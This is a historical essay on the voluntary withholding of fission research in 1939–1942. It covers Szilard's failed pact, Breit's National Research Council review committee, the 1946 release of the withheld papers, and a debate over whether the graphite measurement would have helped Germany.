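# Gregory Breit's 1940 restraint on fission publication and its use as a precedent for AI research secrecy

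## Why did the first attempt to withhold fission research fail in 1939?

In the summer of 1940, physicists in the United States began sending their papers on uranium fission to a committee of colleagues before publication. Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, proposed the scheme and ran the subcommittee that judged the uranium papers. When its members thought a paper might help an enemy, they asked for it to be withheld. The scheme was voluntary, unlike classification, which a government imposes and backs by law. People who argue over whether AI researchers should withhold dangerous results now cite the scheme as a precedent.

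Breit's scheme was the second attempt. In the spring of 1939 Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled Germany and settled in New York, tried to arrange a similar scheme among laboratories in the United States, Britain, France and Denmark. It collapsed within weeks over the publication of one measurement, the number of neutrons released per fission.

### Why the number of neutrons mattered

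Fission is the splitting of a heavy nucleus, such as uranium's, by a neutron, an uncharged particle found in nuclei. The split releases energy and a few more neutrons, which can split other nuclei in turn. If this keeps happening, the result is a chain reaction.

Natural uranium consists almost entirely of two isotopes. Uranium-235, less than one percent of the total, splits readily, while the abundant uranium-238 mostly scatters or captures neutrons without splitting. Slow neutrons split uranium-235 much more effectively than fast ones, so a chain reaction in natural uranium needs a moderator, a material such as graphite or heavy water that slows neutrons while absorbing few of them. A reactor built this way also turns some of its uranium-238 into plutonium, element 94, which, like purified uranium-235, can be used in a bomb. In early 1939 nobody had discovered plutonium or seriously considered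 separating uranium-235 in quantity.

Suppose that each fission frees *n* neutrons and that a fraction *p* of them cause another fission, while the rest escape or are absorbed by other nuclei. One fission then leads to *np* fissions in the next generation, (*np*)² in the one after that, and so on. The reaction dies out if *np* is below 1 and grows if it is above 1. Engineers can raise *p* with purer materials, a larger pile or a better moderator, but they can barely change *n*, which therefore limits the share of neutrons they can lose and still keep the reaction going.

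| Figure | Neutrons per fission (*n*) | Reaction grows if *p* exceeds | Share of neutrons that can go to waste |
|---|---|---|---|
| Columbia University, March 1939 | about 2 | 0.50 | less than 50% |
| True value | about 2.5 | 0.40 | less than 60% |
| Paris, April 1939 | 3 to 4 | 0.33 to 0.25 | less than 67% to 75% |

Suppose 45 percent of the neutrons released by fission cause another fission. If each fission releases two neutrons (*n* = 2), a thousand fissions dwindle to about five after fifty generations. They grow to about 360,000 if *n* is 2.5, and to several trillion if *n* is 3.5. A chain reaction would have seemed barely possible to a physicist who believed the Columbia figure, but likely to one who believed the Paris figure.

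The reaction also grows very fast. In pure uranium-235, with two neutrons per fission and no losses, the number of fissions doubles at every step. A kilogram holds about 2.56 × 10²⁴ nuclei, which is close to 2⁸¹ (about 2.4 × 10²⁴), according to Intel Today's *The Los Alamos Primer* (2017), which corrects an error in the wartime lectures on bomb design. About 80 doublings therefore reach the number of nuclei in the kilogram. Reed (2017), writing in *Physics Today* on the same lectures, puts each step at roughly ten nanoseconds, so the total is a little under a microsecond. A real bomb flies apart before the last few doublings, and the one dropped on Hiroshima fissioned about 2 percent of its uranium.

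### Szilard's proposals

Szilard had worried about chain reactions for years before anyone knew of a nucleus that could sustain one. He thought of the idea while crossing a London street in September 1933, according to the Department of Energy's *Leo Szilard*. He patented it and assigned the patent to the British Admiralty to keep it secret. In 1935 he wrote to Frederick Lindemann, the head of physics at Oxford, proposing that nuclear physicists in England, America and perhaps one or two other countries share results from dangerous research only with one another.

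Drawing on the participants' papers, the historian Spencer Weart found in *Scientists with a secret* (1976) that leading British physicists received Szilard's proposal coolly. They thought the chain reaction unworkable, suspected that Szilard wanted money from the patents, and found secrecy in science alien. They were right about the physics. In Grace's *Interview with Alex Wellerstein* (2014), Wellerstein, also a historian, notes that the patent presupposed a nuclear process nobody had observed, and that Szilard meant to start looking for it in the wrong part of the periodic table. By December 1938 Szilard had given up too, and wrote to the Admiralty to withdraw the patent. A few weeks later he learned that Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann had split uranium in Berlin.

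By late January 1939, it was too late to keep fission itself secret. John Dunning, a physicist at Columbia, wrote in a laboratory notebook on 27 January that the group had "agreed to keep it rigorously quiet" (quoted in *Nuclear Fission*, Badash, Hodes and Tiddens, 1986). But the Danish physicist Niels Bohr and Columbia's Enrico Fermi had already announced the discovery at a conference in Washington, and on 28 January it was on the front page of a Washington newspaper. Physicists still did not know whether fission released neutrons, or how many.

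If a chain reaction proved possible, Szilard wanted to keep that from Germany. According to his reminiscences in *The Intellectual Migration*, Fermi's reply was "Nuts!" When pressed to explain, Fermi put the chance of a chain reaction at about 10 percent and called that remote. Isidor Rabi, a colleague at Columbia, objected that a 10 percent risk is not remote if you might die of it. Szilard thought that he and Fermi both wanted to be conservative, but Fermi took this to mean playing down the possibility, while Szilard took it to mean assuming the worst and preparing for it.

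On 2 February Szilard wrote a tentative letter to Frédéric Joliot, who led the nuclear physics laboratory at the Collège de France in Paris and was, with Fermi, the person most likely to look for the neutrons. Szilard raised the possibility of bombs "extremely dangerous in general and particularly in the hands of certain governments". He added that physicists in New York had discussed stopping publication but had not decided anything. He would send a cable if they did, and the letter was only to help Joliot understand it. Two days later Fermi also wrote to Joliot. He mentioned that he was working on uranium fission and asked for help for another Italian refugee, but did not mention secrecy. Anyone in Paris who compared the two letters would have concluded that Szilard was acting alone and that Fermi, Columbia's leading nuclear physicist, was a competitor.

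### From delay to a proposed pact

Szilard and his colleague Walter Zinn found the neutrons at Columbia on 3 March, using a gram of radium that Szilard had rented with borrowed money. *Instantaneous Emission of Fast Neutrons in the Interaction of Slow Neutrons with Uranium* (Szilard and Zinn, 1939) reports that they set 2.3 kilograms of uranium oxide beside a fast-neutron detector. They counted about 50 pulses a minute when slow neutrons could reach the uranium and 5 when a cadmium sheet blocked them. They used the difference and a separate count of fissions to estimate "about two" neutrons per fission, a figure they called rough. Fermi's group confirmed the emission by another method.

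The Columbia physicists sent their papers to the *Physical Review* on 16 March, the day after German troops marched into what was left of Czechoslovakia. A few days later, Szilard and fellow Hungarian refugee Edward Teller met Fermi in Washington and argued for withholding the papers. Fermi thought publication was basic to scientific morality, but he accepted that in a democracy the majority should decide, and he arranged for the journal to delay the papers indefinitely.

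Szilard could at last send the cable, but before he did, *Nature* printed a note in which Joliot and his collaborators Hans von Halban and Lew Kowarski reported that fission releases neutrons. Fermi concluded that there was no longer a secret to keep. Szilard answered that the number of neutrons was still unpublished, and that if Columbia kept withholding its results, Joliot would have to do the same, because otherwise Columbia would see the French results without sharing its own. They left the decision to George Pegram, the head of the physics department, who took some weeks to make it.

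On 31 March Victor Weisskopf, an Austrian physicist and close friend of Halban, signed a cable to Halban that he and Szilard had drafted together. They proposed that authors keep sending papers to journals as usual, to establish who had found what and when. The journals would delay printing until it was certain that no harm would follow, and cooperating laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark would exchange the results in manuscript. The proposal added protection for priority, the credit for being first, to the 1935 plan.

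The plan won support in both Britain and the United States. The British physicists Patrick Blackett and John Cockcroft promised to back it and expected *Nature* and the Royal Society to cooperate. Richard Roberts and his colleagues at the Carnegie Institution in Washington agreed to withhold future work. John Tate, who handled nearly every important American physics paper as editor of the *Physical Review*, also agreed. Bohr doubted that fission could produce a devastating explosion, and doubted even more that physicists could hide important results from military experts when so much was already public. He still went along with the plan and drafted a letter asking his institute in Copenhagen to withhold its results, but apparently did not send it at once.

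### The French refusal

The French cabled back around 5 April that Szilard's letter had arrived but the promised cable had not. They said the new proposal was "very reasonable but comes too late", because they had learned that Science Service, an American news agency, had told the press about Roberts's work on 24 February.

This last point was a misunderstanding. Roberts had detected delayed neutrons, which fission fragments emit over several seconds after the split and which are far too few to sustain a chain reaction. (Szilard and Zinn also looked for them and saw two doubtful pulses in more than twelve minutes, compared with 45 a minute from the prompt neutrons.) Science Service made matters worse on 16 March by describing the French discovery as "a confirmation of" the Carnegie result, and Science News' *Confirm Release of Neutrons from Splitting Uranium Atoms* (1939) repeated the error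 on 1 April. The French had very likely seen the March release, and it must have looked to them as if the main fact had leaked in America and somebody else was getting the credit.

Szilard immediately cabled to explain that Roberts's paper was harmless, that Roberts's group had promised to cooperate, and that Columbia was still withholding its own papers. Joliot replied that they had studied the question and he thought they should publish now.

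On 19 April Joliot wrote to Szilard to explain the refusal more fully. He claimed to be among the first to understand Szilard's reasons. He said the only reasons for the refusal were that Szilard had not reached all the physicists working on the problem, and that journals and newspapers in France and abroad had already explained what fission might mean for energy. He accepted an agreement in principle, provided it covered every laboratory likely to take up the question.

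The team later recalled other reasons, which Weart collected. Joliot believed in the international fellowship of scientists and disliked secrecy on principle. The three doubted that everyone would keep to an unprecedented pact, which as far as they could tell was being pushed by two Central European refugees on the fringe of the Columbia group. An approach from Fermi, Bohr or a prominent American might have seemed more plausible. If the team waited while others published, it would lose the credit, and with it perhaps the money to develop nuclear power, which it thought was much nearer than any bomb. The three also doubted that manuscripts could circulate through four countries without reaching Germany and the Soviet Union, whose physicists surely understood the importance of chain reactions anyway.

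The two lists of reasons are compatible, since a man declining a colleague's request will more readily mention the newspapers than his grant. The worry about money was real. In the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Spencer Weart’s Interview* (2018), Weart describes French physics between the wars as a constant struggle for funds. He also describes the nuclear physicists of the period as friendly rivals who gladly exchanged ideas and then hurried home to publish first.

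The French also judged the danger reasonably. They pictured a bomb made of many tons of natural uranium, and a bomb of that kind does not work.

### Bad luck and standing obstacles

Weart judges that the effort came "within an inch of success", and several mishaps give this some support. Fermi's letter unintentionally undercut Szilard's. A news agency confused two kinds of neutron. Pegram's final decision to publish, later in April, rested partly on mistakes. He did not know how much support Szilard's friends had gathered outside France. Rabi had also wrongly concluded that the Columbia results were common knowledge after visiting the University of Illinois, where Maurice Goldhaber knew of them because Szilard had told him in confidence.

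The missing cable was partly the result of a delay at Columbia. Szilard had known about the neutrons since 3 March, but he could not announce a policy to Paris until Columbia had agreed on one, which required Fermi to give way, about two weeks later. Kowarski recalled that the French, hearing nothing, assumed the idea had been abandoned and "simply published". Any voluntary pact faces this delay, because its promoter must win over the people at home before promising anything abroad, and competitors keep working in the meantime.

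Even perfect communication would not have removed the other obstacles. One laboratory that published could make everyone else's silence pointless, as Fermi reasoned when the French note appeared. Szilard answered that the laboratories that withheld their results would have an advantage over the one that published, but this assumed that the French needed Columbia's figures, and by 7 April they had their own. Dating papers and delaying their printing protected priority fairly well but did almost nothing for funding, because an unpublished manuscript would not persuade a ministry to pay for a reactor. Joliot's condition, a pact among all laboratories able to work on fission, was even harder to meet because, taken literally, it would have included the German laboratories, which the pact was meant to keep the results from.

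The underlying disagreement was about how likely a weapon was. Szilard was asking scientists to give up assured credit for a discovery to guard against a weapon that Fermi, Bohr and Joliot all thought improbable or distant. Better cables would not have changed that, but the war did. After it began in September 1939, scientists in France, Britain and Germany withheld their fission work. Luck and confusion probably determined how and when the attempt failed in April. But a pact signed that month would still have depended on several competing groups staying silent about a danger most of them doubted, and it probably would not have lasted through the summer.

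### The paper of 22 April

On 7 April the French team sent *Nature* its estimate of 3.5 neutrons per fission. Szilard gave in, Columbia released its papers, and the *Physical Review* printed them in the issue of 15 April. The French paper appeared on 22 April. Its estimate was about one neutron too high, so physicists around the world saw a more encouraging number than the true one.

Governments heard about the French work within days. In Britain, the physicist George Thomson warned officials, and on 26 April the minister responsible for coordinating defense asked the Treasury and the Foreign Office to secure Belgian stocks of uranium. In Germany, as Badash and colleagues relate, Georg Joos of Göttingen wrote to the Reich Ministry of Education, which by 29 April had convened a conference that resolved to obtain all the uranium in the country. The Hamburg chemists Paul Harteck and Wilhelm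 Groth sent a separate letter to the German War Office on 24 April about the possibility of an explosive, and by the summer the army had an office for nuclear research. The Soviet case is less clear. The physicist Igor Tamm reportedly told students that the discovery meant a bomb able to destroy a city, and Weart suggests that the French work may have prompted Igor Kurchatov and others to write to the Soviet Academy of Sciences about uranium.

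The German letters followed the Paris paper so closely that it almost certainly prompted them. If the Paris group had withheld it, some German laboratory would presumably still have measured the neutrons before long, because Germany had capable nuclear physicists and chemists, Hahn among them. Withholding the paper would only have delayed the German work, and nobody can now estimate by how long. The Paris group went on publishing. In May, Adler and von Halban (1939) wrote openly in *Control of the Chain Reaction involved in Fission of the Uranium Nucleus* of the danger that a system rich in uranium might explode.

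Szilard sounded calm about the defeat when he wrote to Joliot on 5 July. He regretted the lack of a common policy, but said that the really dangerous questions had not yet come up. If they did, he wrote, it might still be possible to halt certain kinds of publication "and so to establish a sort of second line of defense".

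## How did Breit's committee work?

Szilard started on the second line of defense with his own work. On 6 February 1940 he submitted a short letter on chain reactions in uranium and carbon to Tate, the editor of the *Physical Review*. He asked Tate to keep it from the printers until he released it by telegram. Mitchell (1940), the publications manager of the American Institute of Physics, confirmed that the New York office would hold the manuscript. A full paper followed on 14 February. Weart describes it as containing elaborate calculations for a reactor and concluding that there was a strong possibility of making one work.

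Szilard told Tate that the government had shown some interest in the subject and that it would be courteous to consult Washington before printing. Nobody in Washington had yet asked Szilard to delay publication, and when he sent the full paper he wrote that he did not think such a request very likely. Tate handled the paper like any other, accepting it in April and suggesting that Szilard shorten it and take account of newer experiments, but it stayed unprinted because Szilard wanted it held back.

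Late that month Szilard also persuaded Herbert Anderson, a graduate student who worked with Fermi, to hold back his doctoral thesis on neutron absorption in uranium, which was already in proof. Pegram asked Fermi to keep quiet about a measurement on carbon. All of them were at Columbia, where Szilard could argue with people in person. Tate, in Minneapolis, had nobody to ask if a worrying paper arrived from another university.

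Szilard had hoped the government would fill this gap. In October 1939 President Roosevelt had set up an Advisory Committee on Uranium under Lyman Briggs, the director of the National Bureau of Standards, but it rarely met. When Szilard raised secrecy with the committee on 27 April 1940, the only answer came from Admiral Harold Bowen, who was there as an observer. Bowen suggested that the uranium scientists get together and impose on themselves whatever censorship they thought necessary, with no action by the government.

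Szilard was already delaying his own two manuscripts when Briggs asked him to do so. He passed the request on to Tate on 23 May. He warned that more such papers would probably arrive, with or without a request for delay, and that this might raise "questions of principle".

### A committee inside the National Research Council

Breit had known Szilard and Eugene Wigner, a Hungarian physicist at Princeton, for years, and long talks with them had convinced him that fission papers were dangerous. Unlike them, he belonged to the National Academy of Sciences, an independent body that advises the government on request. The Academy had recently elected him, and he served in the physical sciences division of its operating arm, the National Research Council. At a division meeting, he proposed a committee to control what American journals published.

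Accounts differ on when Breit made his proposal and when the committee was formed. In *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the government's 1945 report on the bomb project, Smyth dates the proposal to the division's April meeting and the committee to a little later that spring. Weart dates the proposal to around the beginning of June. In a history of Briggs's bureau, its successor NIST says only that control took effect after Germany invaded Denmark and Norway, which it did on 9 April. By 30 May Szilard knew that the division had appointed Breit, Pegram and Jesse Beams of the University of Virginia to look into uranium, so the proposal must have come before June. Most likely Breit made it in April, the division chose the committee's members in May, and he wrote to the editors in June.

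The sources also disagree about the chairman. Smyth and the National Academies' *The Academy in World War II* both name Luther Eisenhart, a Princeton mathematician. The latter adds that the academy and the council formalized the body in June as their Advisory Committee on Scientific Publications. Breit told Weart by telephone that the chairman was Frank Jewett (*Gregory Breit*, 1975), though he recalled that Eisenhart had chaired the meeting that picked the committee. Jewett was president of the academy at the time, so Breit could easily have confused the two men after 35 years. Smyth's account is better because he wrote within five years of the events and had worked on the uranium project himself.

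Breit chaired only the uranium subcommittee. *Classification Under the Atomic Energy Act*, a history of American secrecy rules, calls this subcommittee the Reference Committee, but Smyth lists the two as separate bodies.

| | Reference Committee | Uranium subcommittee |
|---|---|---|
| Chairman | L. P. Eisenhart | G. Breit |
| Other members | G. B. Pegram, H. C. Urey, G. Breit, L. H. Weed, E. G. Wever, H. Fletcher, W. M. Clark, E. B. Fred | G. B. Pegram, H. C. Urey, E. Wigner, L. J. Briggs, J. W. Beams |
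| Remit | Any field of possible military interest | Uranium fission |

Breit recalled that he named his group for isotopes because he did not want to mention uranium. The academy's files support his account, listing the group as the reference committee on nuclear physics and isotopes. Weart writes that physicists ran the procedure with no government participation. The procedure did have no government authority, but Briggs, who sat on the subcommittee, was a federal official and chaired the president's uranium committee.

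### What happened to a paper

An editor who received a doubtful paper sent a copy to Breit, either directly or through Eisenhart. Breit usually mailed it to all the subcommittee members and collected their comments. They judged whether it should be published, and Breit told the editor the result. Some papers were returned as harmless. If the members thought a paper was sensitive, the editor held it, and Breit planned to circulate it privately to a limited number of people working on the subject.

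It is unclear which papers editors had to submit. Breit, writing to them on his own initiative, proposed that they submit papers relating to fission. The National Academies' history likewise says that the journals agreed to submit all papers on uranium. According to Smyth, editors sent in only papers they had doubts about publishing. The difference matters because an editor outside the uranium work would have struggled to tell which papers were sensitive. Even specialists could overlook a paper's significance. On 15 June, the *Physical Review* printed a paper on element 93 by Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson of Berkeley, who had not seen its bearing on fission. The protests that followed won the scheme more support.

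The best-known papers that the *Physical Review* withheld also came from Berkeley. Szilard (1940) saw the risk early, and in July and August 1940 he wrote to Ernest Lawrence, who headed the Berkeley laboratory, about the substance of mass 239 that McMillan and Abelson had made from uranium. He wrote that if it turned out to split under slow neutrons, Lawrence should keep the fact a closely guarded secret. He expected that if Berkeley sent such a result to the *Physical Review*, someone would officially ask Lawrence to delay publication. He worried more that the news would leak through the newspapers, which Breit's scheme did not cover.

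The first of the Berkeley letters reached the *Physical Review* in January 1941, according to APS News' *How the Discovery Papers on Plutonium Were Finally Published After World War II* (2024). Glenn Seaborg, McMillan, Joseph Kennedy and Arthur Wahl had bombarded uranium with deuterons, the nuclei of heavy hydrogen, and turned some of it into element 93. Part of that decayed into what they suspected was element 94, plutonium. In March, Seaborg, Wahl and Kennedy confirmed this in a second letter with the same title, but the journal printed neither letter.

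APS News credits the decision to the journal's editors, but Breit was very probably involved. The catalogue entry for the American Physical Society's *Physical Review records, 1940-1947* describes them as mainly Breit's and Tate's correspondence about the voluntary restrictions and lists Seaborg among the correspondents.

Nobody appears to have published a count of the papers that editors referred to Breit or that his subcommittee held back. The figures may well exist, since the National Academies' *Central Policy Files 1940-1945* (1981), a guide to the academy's archive, lists folders titled "Censorship of Manuscripts" for 1940–1941 and "Survey of Papers Withheld" for 1944–1945. The nearest published number is 18, the count of withheld letters and articles on nuclear physics that Tate listed in 1946. It covers only one journal and doesn't include the papers the subcommittee let through.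 Smyth, an insider writing an official report, calls the arrangement "very successful in preventing publication" and congratulates the country's scientists on their complete cooperation, but nobody can check his assessment without the figures.

### Why authors and editors agreed

Breit told the editors that he expected to publish the withheld papers eventually, as a book or in some other form. Each would carry its original date and an acknowledgment of its author's public spirit. This protected the authors' claims to priority, as Szilard's 1939 plan would have done.

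Szilard thought a promise of credit after the war was not enough for younger physicists. He had written to Briggs that withholding a paper was a real sacrifice for a physicist who had not yet made a name, and that nobody should ask for it without offering compensation. He suggested an addition to the physicist's university salary, perhaps from a special fund. Breit's plan included no money. The promise of later credit was much less useful to someone like Anderson than to Lawrence, whose reputation was secure. Anderson would soon need a job and could not show an employer an unprinted thesis.

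Breit remembered that some people at the council meeting were skeptical of the plan, among them the physicist Lee DuBridge, who later told him that Breit had been right. But the leading scientists and the journal editors accepted it, mainly because of the war. German troops were then pursuing what was left of the French army, and Lawrence told Breit that he would have opposed any such procedure six months earlier but now felt the country was "in many respects essentially on a war basis".

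Other things had changed since the 1939 pact failed. British, French and German physicists were now withholding their own fission work, so an American who kept quiet was much less likely to see a foreign rival publish the same result. The request now came from a National Academy member acting for a council committee, rather than from two refugees. Breit also needed the cooperation of American editors only. The wider committee went on recruiting journals in other fields, and within a year 237 were cooperating.

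Breit also had no formal way to decide whom to trust. He wrote to Fermi, Wigner, Urey and others, and relied on them without any official clearance. He left Szilard out because, as he recalled, there was some prejudice against him. He also had great trouble over Hans Bethe, a German-born physicist at Cornell, because someone in a high position feared that Bethe was unreliable. This account rests on Breit's memory, but Smyth's lists confirm that neither Szilard nor Bethe sat on either committee. Szilard, who had argued longest for withholding papers, therefore had no vote on which ones to withhold, though he kept pressing individual authors by letter and still attended government meetings on uranium.

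### The release of 1946

After the war, Tate acted to keep Breit's promise. On 5 March 1946 he sent his 18 withheld items to be published, among them the two letters on element 94. The same day he wrote to Edward Condon, the president of the American Physical Society, to give him a chance to stop them. Condon answered three weeks later. He agreed that further delay served no purpose and would hold up research, but he said the atmosphere was so full of "spy scare hysteria" that he wanted Tate to check in every possible way. He suggested asking Richard Tolman, who had just stepped down as head of the bomb project's declassification committee.

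Tate wrote to Tolman on 29 March that the authors favored publishing and that he believed the letters contained nothing the Smyth report had not already indicated. He added that it was probably a little late to stop them because Condon had taken so long.

Tolman replied on 4 April that a withheld article belonged to its author, and that neither the author nor the editor was legally required to consult anyone. He thought a prudent editor would still seek advice, because an article might breach the Espionage Act and a few might contain things best removed. He recommended John Ruhoff, the Army officer in charge of declassification. It is unknown whether Tate ever contacted Ruhoff. Both Berkeley letters appeared in the April issue, more than five years after the first had arrived. The authors still received credit for the work, for which Seaborg and McMillan shared the 1951 Nobel Prize in Chemistry.

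Szilard had a harder time with the paper that had started the restraint. In April 1946 he told Tate that an author should not have to decide whether a paper was safe to print, and asked Tate to submit it to some authority. Tate referred him to Ruhoff and mentioned that Tolman, the former head of declassification, had declined to make recommendations in other cases. In 1940 an editor in doubt could write to Breit, but by 1946 Szilard, Tate and Tolman were all trying to pass the decision to somebody else.

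In May Szilard sent in a shortened version. He also asked to change the paper's date from 16 to 21 February 1940, because he had corrected an error a few days after submitting it. As proof he enclosed a copy of the corrected page that he had mailed to himself at the time to get a postmark. At first the editors would print only the original text, but Tate later allowed the corrected page and a few notes. By August, four months after the Berkeley letters appeared in print, the Army had asked Szilard not to publish for the time being and had mentioned objections from the Patent Office, which he said he did not understand.

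### From voluntary review to military secrecy

While Breit was signing up editors, the government began to build its own secrecy system. In June 1940 Roosevelt created the National Defense Research Committee, led by the engineer Vannevar Bush, and put a reorganized uranium committee under it. Briggs stayed on as chairman, and Breit, Beams, Pegram and Urey were all members. Five of the six men who reviewed fission papers for the journals therefore also advised the government on fission research. The sixth, Wigner, did not, but Breit had permission to consult him. The overlap made them better reviewers, since they knew which secret work a paper might reveal. It also gave Breit official standing when he made requests, though complying with them was still voluntary.

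In August, Bush's committee adopted Army and Navy rules for classification. Whoever wrote a document classified it provisionally, and the committee's secretary made the final decision. Key employees needed clearance from the service that sponsored their research. Under a rule known as compartmentalization, people were to receive only the classified information their own task required. According to *Classification Under the Atomic Energy Act*, civilian science administrators introduced this rule, apparently to convince the armed forces that academics could keep secrets, though many scientists later blamed the Army for it.

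In his interview with Grace, Wellerstein describes how secrecy developed gradually between 1939 and 1943. Individual scientists first censored themselves, as Szilard did with his reactor paper. Physicists then practiced what he calls "community censorship" through their journals. Next, civilians under Bush ran government secrecy until the Army took over. These stages overlapped. When the Berkeley letters arrived in early 1941, the journals' voluntary review was running alongside Bush's classification rules. The people who set up the early stages expected the secrecy to be temporary, and even the military planners thought most of it would end soon after the war.

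Breit was more cautious than many of his colleagues. In early 1942 he took charge of research on fast neutrons, which bomb design depended on, at the project's laboratory in Chicago. He resigned in May, partly because he thought the laboratory was lax about security, and J. Robert Oppenheimer replaced him. *Classification Under the Atomic Energy Act* lists Breit's secretiveness about this research as one probable cause of delay to the American bomb, along with Briggs's failure to pass on a British report that a bomb was feasible. Withholding results from the public had done the project little harm, but the people who had to build the bomb needed them.

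The Army took over responsibility for the project in June 1942. By then most physicists had gone into war work and were writing few papers that a journal could print. TIME reported during the war that the *Physical Review* had gone from two issues a month to one because there was so little new research that was not secret. It also reported that the American Physical Society's 1942 meeting in Baltimore heard 50 papers instead of the usual 150 or more. Referrals to Breit's subcommittee fell, in Smyth's words, "practically to the vanishing point", although the arrangement was still nominally in effect in June 1945.

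## Did withholding the papers slow Germany or the Soviet Union?

Between early 1940 and 1942, American physicists withheld several important fission results from publication. The usual argument that this restraint worked is that publishing a measurement on carbon might have helped German reactor research. Historians who have studied the German wartime reports give good reasons to doubt that argument. The plutonium results are stronger, though still modest, evidence that the restraint worked.

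### The carbon measurement

A reactor running on natural uranium needs a moderator with a small absorption cross section, and in early 1940 nobody knew whether carbon's was small enough. That April, Anderson and Fermi measured it at Columbia with four short tons of graphite. They got 3.0 millibarns, small enough that graphite would probably work. By Szilard's account, Fermi "really lost his temper" when Szilard suggested not publishing the figure. Pegram had second thoughts and asked Fermi to keep it secret. Both interventions came from within Columbia, and Breit's subcommittee had no part in them.

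Weart argues that publishing the figure might conceivably have changed the course of the war. German physicists wrongly concluded from their own experiments that carbon absorbed too many neutrons. They turned to heavy water, which contains deuterium in place of ordinary hydrogen, and never got enough of it. *Classification Under the Atomic Energy Act* gives the same account and calls the carbon report probably the most important paper that American scientists voluntarily withheld.

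Walther Bothe and Peter Jensen did the decisive German experiment at Heidelberg in January 1941. They sent neutrons through a tightly packed sphere of Siemens graphite bricks and measured the diffusion length *L*, which describes how far slow neutrons spread before something absorbs them. It came to about 36 centimeters. They then used the formula

σₐ = 1 / (3*N*²σₛ*L*²)

where σₐ is the absorption cross section, *N* the number of nuclei per unit volume and σₛ the scattering cross section, a measure of how readily nuclei deflect neutrons. The result was 9.2 millibarns for the graphite. To find out how much of this came from impurities, Bothe burned some graphite and tested the ash, which accounted for 1.7 millibarns. That left 7.5 for carbon itself, with an uncertainty of 1. Karl-Heinz Höcker, a colleague on the German project, had calculated that no chain reaction could grow if the figure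 exceeded 7.8. Bothe concluded that graphite was unsuitable unless the uranium was enriched, meaning that it contained more than the natural share of uranium-235.

Park, Herzele and Koeth (2024), in *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations*, reanalyzed the experiment with modern data. Bothe had relied on a prewar Columbia measurement that put carbon's scattering cross section (σₛ) at 4 barns, when it is about 4.9. This inflated his absorption figure by roughly a fifth. He had also missed most of the boron in the graphite, because much of it had escaped as vapor when the graphite burned. Boron absorbs slow neutrons more than 200,000 times as readily as carbon does, and Bothe attributed its absorption to the carbon.

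The Americans used nearly the same wrong scattering figure, and boron puzzled them too. About two weeks before Bothe's experiment, Fermi burned some graphite and found less than half the neutron absorption that a manufacturer's boron measurement implied. Szilard guessed correctly that boron was escaping with the fumes, but the manufacturer's physicist thought little would be lost that way.

Fermi's measurement of 3.0 millibarns for neutron absorption in graphite was itself lucky. Park and colleagues think he got a value close to that of pure carbon "almost certainly by mistake", because flaws in his method hid the effect of impurities in commercial graphite. When the project repeated the measurement at Chicago in 1942, it got 4.9 millibarns.

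The table compares the graphites by their absorption in millibarns. The last column gives the average number of times a slow neutron bounces off a nucleus before it is absorbed, calculated by dividing the modern scattering figure by the corrected absorption.

| Material | Wartime figure | Corrected figure | Collisions before absorption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pure carbon | 3.0 (Columbia), 7.5 (Heidelberg), 4.9 (Chicago) | 3.2 | about 1,550 |
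| Purified American graphite, late 1942 | 5.0 | 4.1 | about 1,200 |
| Speer graphite, spring 1942 | 5.5 | 4.5 | about 1,100 |
| Ordinary American graphites | 6.4 to 6.7 | 5.2 to 5.5 | about 900 to 950 |
| Siemens graphite | 9.2 | 7.7 | about 640 |

### Would the figure have helped Germany?

By the summer of 1940, Werner Heisenberg, the best-known physicist on the German project, had predicted 3.0 millibarns for carbon. If Columbia had published its matching measurement then, it would have made Bothe's result look suspicious and pointed to impurities in his graphite.

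But the Germans found the impurities without American help. In April 1941 Wilhelm Hanle of Göttingen reported that Siemens graphite contained about seven boron atoms per million and a little cadmium, enough to more than double its neutron absorption. His report contradicts Ord's claim in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (2022) that the Germans never worked out their error.

Army Ordnance, the office in charge of the project, considered Hanle's findings and still chose heavy water. The historian Walker, in *Heisenberg, Goudsmit and the German Atomic Bomb*, calls this a reasonable decision on economic grounds. A graphite reactor needed much more uranium and moderator than a heavy-water reactor, and boron-free graphite looked prohibitively expensive. Heavy water was easier to get because Germany had occupied Norway, where Norsk Hydro already produced it. The Germans ordered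 the company to raise its annual output from 20 liters to a metric ton.

Park and colleagues stress the shortage of coke, the raw material for graphite. The purest kind came from petroleum, and Siemens had received no American petroleum coke since January 1940. German steelmakers were also short of coke. In a February 1942 review, the army acknowledged the boron in Bothe's sample but judged it practically impossible to make purer carbon.

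The story of Bothe's fatal mistake seems to have started with Heisenberg. In 1946, after reading Smyth's report and learning that the Americans had succeeded with graphite, he drafted an article that blamed Bothe's measurement for holding up the project. Bothe protested, and Heisenberg changed the wording, but Walker found that the story kept circulating and that David Irving repeated it in his history of the German project. Weart's article, written in 1976, cites Irving's book for the German side, along with Bothe and Jensen's own report. He would not have learned from either source that the army knew about the boron when it made its decision.

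American experience also suggests that Germany would have gained little. Fermi had his figure in April 1940, yet his group did not come close to a chain reaction until May 1942, when each generation of fissions in a test pile produced 0.995 times as many in the next. The graphite for that pile came from the Speer company, which used an exceptionally pure petroleum coke from Pennsylvania. The group then needed 250 tons of even purer graphite, which it got because the government took over the largest manufacturer's production. The group's reactor first worked in December 1942.

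By then the German army had given up on building a bomb during the war. According to Walker, in the winter of 1941–42 its experts recommended an industrial effort, but Army Ordnance turned them down because of the military situation, competing demands and scarce materials.

Weart's argument still has some force. If the Germans had been convinced in mid-1940 that graphite could work, they would have had about 18 months to look for a purer supply before the army made its decision. A Siemens manager told Heisenberg in 1947 that the firm could have provided a small quantity in 1940, but that would not have been enough to build a reactor. Publication might even have hurt the German project by encouraging the Germans to use scarce coke on a design that needed better graphite than they could make.

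### Graphite in Britain and the Soviet Union

The Americans' silence also kept their findings from friendly countries. Halban and Kowarski, who had already settled on heavy water, escaped to England when France fell, and the British chose heavy water too. Ord adds that the British measured graphite incorrectly and rejected it until the Americans told them of the mistake.

Weart and Ord seem to disagree about the Soviet Union. Weart says Soviet scientists did not at first seriously consider carbon. Ord says they correctly worked out how good a moderator graphite would be and "even published this in *Physical Review* in 1940".

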